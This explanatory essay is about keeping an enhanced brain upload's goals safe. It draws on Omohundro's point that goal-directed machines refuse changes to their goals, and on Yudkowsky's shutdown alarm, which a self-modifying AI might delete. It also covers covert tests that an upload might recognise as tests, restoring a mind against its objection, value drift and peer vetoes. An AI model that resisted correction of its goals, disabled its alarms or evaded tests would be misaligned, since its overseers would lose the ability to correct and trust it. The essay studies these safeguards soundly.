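The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goal-directed machines would try to keep their goals. He imagined a machine that loves books and could become one that enjoys burning them. Suppose it expects to save 1,000 books if it keeps its present goal and none if it adopts the new one. It makes the choice while it still has its present goal, so it compares the two futures by the number of books saved, gives no weight to the satisfaction it would later get from burning them, and refuses the change.

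This protection works only if the machine can predict what a change will do to it. A machine that rewrites itself might make a million changes. To have a 99 percent chance that none goes wrong, it would need to keep the risk from each change to about one in 100 million.

Keeping a goal fixed protects bad goals as well as good ones. Yudkowsky worried that programmers would make mistakes on their first attempt, and that a self-modifying machine with a fixed goal wouldn't let anyone correct them. He therefore wanted a goal system that people could keep correcting even as the machine rewrote itself.

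### Why this works less well for people

Humans have no single utility function U for scoring the alternatives. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred hates Steve and has decided to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred could edit his own brain, the result might depend on his mood. He might remove the hatred when calm, or his moral objection to killing Steve when enraged. Either edit would probably last, because the new Fred would have less reason to reverse it.

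People also don't know everything they care about. Yudkowsky thinks human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and he ridicules the idea of giving an AI ten commandments, because the AI would ignore everything the commandments left out. An upload who listed her values before rewriting herself would have the same problem. She might remember honesty and curiosity but forget how much she enjoys being teased by her friends.

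A fully reflective upload could perhaps protect her goals as well as Omohundro's machine could. But she would have to make most of the dangerous changes before reaching that stage, while she still understood herself poorly. If those changes damaged her goals, she would then be very good at preserving the damaged ones.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky says that an AI can read its own code and replay a thought in slow motion, while an unaided human can't. He also argues that humans tend to overestimate themselves and to abuse power, and that an AI needn't share these faults. An upload would therefore be likely to decide too soon that she was ready for her next enhancement. But he accepts that the first mind beyond human level, whether an uploaded person or a friendly AI, may face philosophical problems that nobody could have anticipated.

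Yudkowsky was less even-handed in a mailing-list message, *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*. He warned that bad programming, bad hardware and a freak mishap might combine to ruin a human during uploading and upgrading. He suggested that it might be more rational to build a powerful AI and let it do the upgrading. This doesn't help people who want uploads because they don't trust anyone to build such an AI.

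### Testing an enhanced upload

A thorough examination would have to go far beyond an interview. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company testing Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of people. The company secretly puts her in virtual situations where her goals conflict with humanity's interests. It makes her believe she has escaped, then gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her goals or kill her enemies. It also checks how she behaves after betrayal and bereavement. Whenever she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory of the test, adjust her brain and try again.

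Tests like these could expose someone who is kind only when life is going well. But a pass is less convincing if engineers keep making new versions of Emma until one passes. Suppose every version has damaged motives, and the test wrongly approves 5 percent of such uploads (an invented figure). After 60 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent.

The engineers could keep a second set of tests in reserve and never adjust an upload to pass it. If the second set missed damage as often as the first, but independently of it, it would catch 95 percent of the damaged uploads that the first missed. The second set would help less as uploads became cleverer than their examiners, because they may recognise both sets as tests.

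### Small changes and saved versions

Making one small change at a time helps engineers identify which change damaged the upload's goals, so they can restore the version saved just before it. A saved copy of the original upload also preserves her goals perfectly, but it has no effect on the world unless somebody runs it. The enhanced upload may object to being restored, with good reason, since she would lose everything she has learned and experienced since the copy was made. Somebody else should therefore hold the saved copies.

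Restoring an upload also can't undo what she did in the meantime, such as sending a copy of herself to another country or helping somebody build an AI. So each new version should have little power outside a secure computer until others have reviewed her.

Yudkowsky proposed a simple alarm for self-improving AI that might also work for uploads. For example, a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day should stop improving itself once it has made 50,000 since the programmers last approved its progress. At 51,000, it should save its state and shut down. He admitted that the count would miss a small number of very large improvements. A program able to rewrite itself might also delete the alarm if it didn't understand the alarm's purpose.

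A stricter rule would forbid any change the engineers didn't understand, which would rule out breeding uploads for intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky lists directed evolution as a way to wipe out humanity, because nothing in the process holds the goal fixed.

Understanding each change separately isn't enough, though. Yudkowsky points out that trusted parts may not be trustworthy in combination. For example, a better memory and stronger concentration might each be harmless but together let an upload brood over one insult for years. The rule would also forbid nearly all enhancement until neuroscience was far more advanced, and uploads in a hurry would be tempted to relax it.

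The 2016 breeding proposal suggested long gaps between rounds instead, so that the improved uploads could look for ways to prevent further drift. The gaps would also give them time to notice slow damage. But the longer the breeding had gone on, the more these uploads might have drifted themselves.

### A hundred approved steps

Values can drift far from the original's even if every step is carefully approved. If each version keeps 99 percent of its predecessor's values and the losses never reverse, the share of the original's values left after n steps is 0.99ⁿ.

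| Steps | Kept from the previous version | Kept from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 50 | 99% | 61% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 200 | 99% | 13% |

An upload's values can drift far from the original human's without anyone lying or making a mistake. At every review, the upload approves a successor who shares nearly all her values, but the original would never have agreed to the total change.

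Drift is easier to detect when reviewers compare each version with the original. If each version keeps 99 percent of the previous one's values and tests can't detect a difference smaller than 2 percent, reviewers who compare each version only with the one before it will never notice the drift. Reviewers who compare it with the original will notice a difference of about 3 percent at the third step. If they insist on keeping at least 90 percent of the original's values, they will stop after ten steps. To get through 100 steps within that limit, each version would have to keep about 99.9 percent.

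These percentages are only an illustration, because values don't come in equal units. The 1 percent lost at some step could be a taste for jazz or the reluctance to kill. Losing a prejudice would also count as a loss, so a strict limit might stop an upload from becoming a better person.

It would make more sense to treat the limit as a reason to investigate. When an upload got too far from the original, she would stop enhancing herself while others worked out what had changed and explained it to a restored copy of the original. If they approved the change, they could let her continue. But they should keep comparing her with the original, because if they made the latest version the new standard after every approval, they would again be comparing each version only with the one before it.

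Yudkowsky recommends something similar for predicting what a wiser person would want. We can ask what a person, Fred, would consider wise if he knew more, and then ask that wiser Fred the same question. At each step, we have to track how far the answer has moved from today's Fred.

### Who can stop an upload?

An upload shouldn't be the only judge of her own enhancement, so unmodified peers would have to review it. They would need the power to stop her, but it would be safer if they couldn't edit her, because they might gradually replace her values with their own. Yudkowsky suggested a similar limit for the programmers of his proposed AI, who could switch it off but not steer it. He considered a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

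People can steer an outcome with vetoes alone if they use them often enough. Peers who reject 15 versions of an upload and accept the 16th have in effect chosen one version out of 16. Yudkowsky measures this influence in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice, so choosing one version out of 16 equals log₂ 16 = 4 bits. He would allow his programmers about three attempts, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, but would want them to rethink their whole strategy as soon as the first one failed.

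Unmodified peers will eventually be unable to follow an upload's reasoning, and will then have to either trust her explanation or stop her. They could ask a slightly enhanced colleague for help, and that colleague could ask a more enhanced one, but these reviewers would have altered minds too. The peers' veto is therefore most useful early on, and the safest policy may be to stop enhancing uploads while the peers can still understand what they are approving.

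They will also need enough time. A hundred reviews lasting one month each would take biological humans about eight years. Unmodified uploads running at 1,000 times human speed could finish in three days, but a rival group of equally fast uploads could skip the reviews and get eight subjective years ahead. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky warned that a project with a short lead could pause its AI's self-improvement only briefly. Uploads would have the same difficulty, so patient enhancement depends on the inspections and agreements that would prevent a race.

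A project could at least avoid adding its own pressure to hurry. If it pays engineers only for making uploads more intelligent, they will resent delays. It would have to reward a person who finds a good reason to reverse six months of work at least as well as the person who did the work.

### Choosing the first uploads

Carefully selecting the person to upload gives the upload better goals to start with. *Uploading Brain into Computer* compares this to choosing what sort of god we would like to have. It proposes advertising worldwide for volunteers between 21 and 65, then putting them through deliberately long and tedious personality tests. The finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so that the researchers could observe their daily behavior and the candidates would have time to change their minds.

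The project would exclude people with significant brain injuries, certain psychiatric disorders or convictions for violent crimes. It would also exclude its own researchers and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer. The Human Genome Project barred its laboratory staff from donating DNA partly for that reason. The ideal candidate would be compassionate, dislike conflict and know a lot about AI.

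Some of these criteria could do harm. The paper favours people who value "stimulation", which it defines as excitement, novelty and challenge, because such people tend to be satisfied with their lives. But they may also be unusually fond of risk, and the tedious tests could make this worse by removing everyone except the most eager. Someone who hates conflict may be pleasant to live with but reluctant to stop a colleague's enhancement.

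Suppose 10 percent of suitable people are reckless, and reckless people are five times as likely to volunteer. Then 36 percent of the volunteers will be reckless. If selectors reject 80 percent of the reckless candidates and wrongly reject 20 percent of the cautious ones, the reckless share falls to about 12 percent. With these invented numbers, fairly good screening only brings the reckless share back to about what it was among all suitable people. It might help to approach suitable people who hadn't applied, provided they were completely free to refuse.

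The paper also recommends choosing volunteers from several cultures, mainly so that other people will accept the uploads more readily and the volunteers will have company in a strange situation. This variety would also make the uploads better at checking one another.

Choosing carefully whom to upload would do little to control what happens later. One participant in the online debate about uploading could think of very few people they would trust not to abuse power, and noted that people who all consider their own goals good may consider one another's bad. Living with the researchers for a few months would show how well they cooperate in everyday life, but not how they would behave if they could outthink everyone else.

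### A breathing space to grow up

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Samantha Atkins asks Yudkowsky why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of relying on an AI. She objects that a friendly AI would be an alien "gift", and that humanity should grow until it can solve its own problems.

Yudkowsky answered that the best solution he could imagine was for an AI to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act where those wishes agreed, giving civilisation something like emergency first aid without deciding its whole future. As people grew wiser, their own votes would gradually replace the AI's predictions. He thought humanity would still be solving its own problems, at a very abstract level, because the AI's programmers and the donors who funded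 it would be human.

Protection from dangerous AI would make it much easier to enhance uploads patiently. They could spend a century on one change, reverse it and try again, without worrying that somebody else would build one in the meantime. Yudkowsky's main advice to humanity, once an AI provided such protection, was to take things slowly. Without protection, any safeguard that takes time also gives others longer to build a dangerous AI.

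But Yudkowsky's answer doesn't help people who want uploads to come before powerful AI, because it requires an AI that is already safe and strong enough to protect everyone. He also presented the idea as provisional and said he might abandon it in 2005.

His more recent position, which favours enhancing people before anyone builds superhuman AI, is closer to the order Atkins preferred. The halt he and Soares want would provide the breathing space, and governments, instead of an AI, would do the protecting. Uploading could also benefit from such a halt, if it lasted long enough.

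### What the safeguards would do to uploads

Many of these safeguards would be serious wrongs if done to a biological human, and the same concern applies to uploads if they are people. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in Emma's treatment, several of which follow directly from measures that would help keep an upload's goals intact.

| Safeguard | Possible wrong to the upload |
|---|---|
| Staging a false escape or bereavement | Deception and suffering |
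| Recording all her thoughts | Surveillance |
| Removing unwanted beliefs or goals | Brainwashing |
| Deleting versions that fail | Destruction |
| Keeping her on a secure computer | Confinement |
| Limiting her enhancement | Stunting |

Emma goes through about ten million subjective years of goal testing and adjustment in less than two calendar years, before the company lets customers use her. Bradley and Saad think that even someone who doubts she is conscious should accept at least a 1 percent chance that she has interests comparable to a human's. At 1 percent, the expected amount of testing done to someone with such interests would be 100,000 subjective years.

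Bradley and Saad point out that saving failed versions instead of deleting them may mean wrongfully creating more people, and somebody would still have to make sure that nobody ever destroyed the files. Giving Emma a few happy years after tormenting her wouldn't erase the wrong either, and it would do nothing for the versions that no longer exist.

The company might say that if it treated Emma well, a less scrupulous rival would win. Bradley and Saad reply that this excuse helps create the race it describes, because every company can use it. They accept that preventing a catastrophe might in principle justify mistreating an upload, but they would set a very high bar.

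Consent to being deceived by examiners is more promising for the upload plan than for Emma, because she is a composite of many people and nobody could ask her permission before she existed. A human volunteer could agree before the scan that examiners may deceive her upload, much as people agree to take part in psychology experiments without knowing exactly what will happen, and the upload would remember agreeing.

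That wouldn't cover everything. *Uploading Brain into Computer* admits that nobody could give volunteers a complete list of the risks. A volunteer's friends and relatives would also lose their privacy, since her memories include them. And an upload might feel differently about deletion once she faced it herself. Bradley and Saad note that someone who consents at one point in a process that drastically alters her mind may not consent at another.

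Mistreatment could also undermine safety. An upload who learned that her examiners had falsely told her that her mother had died might never trust them again, and they would need her cooperation once she became too clever to test. They could erase her memory of the deception, but that would wrong her again, and they would have to keep the erasure secret too.

A project that took these objections seriously would tell uploads as much as possible about the tests, avoid creating versions it expected to delete, and stop at modest enhancements. It would catch fewer hidden faults, so it would have to depend more on choosing good people and making very small changes.

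It would also have to decide what to do if an enhanced upload withdrew her consent. Restoring her earlier version against her will might destroy a person who had done nothing wrong. Letting her continue would leave a powerful mind running without the tests that might show whether her goals had changed. The least bad option may be to let her live at ordinary speed, without further enhancement or access to AI research, but that would still confine her and limit her growth.
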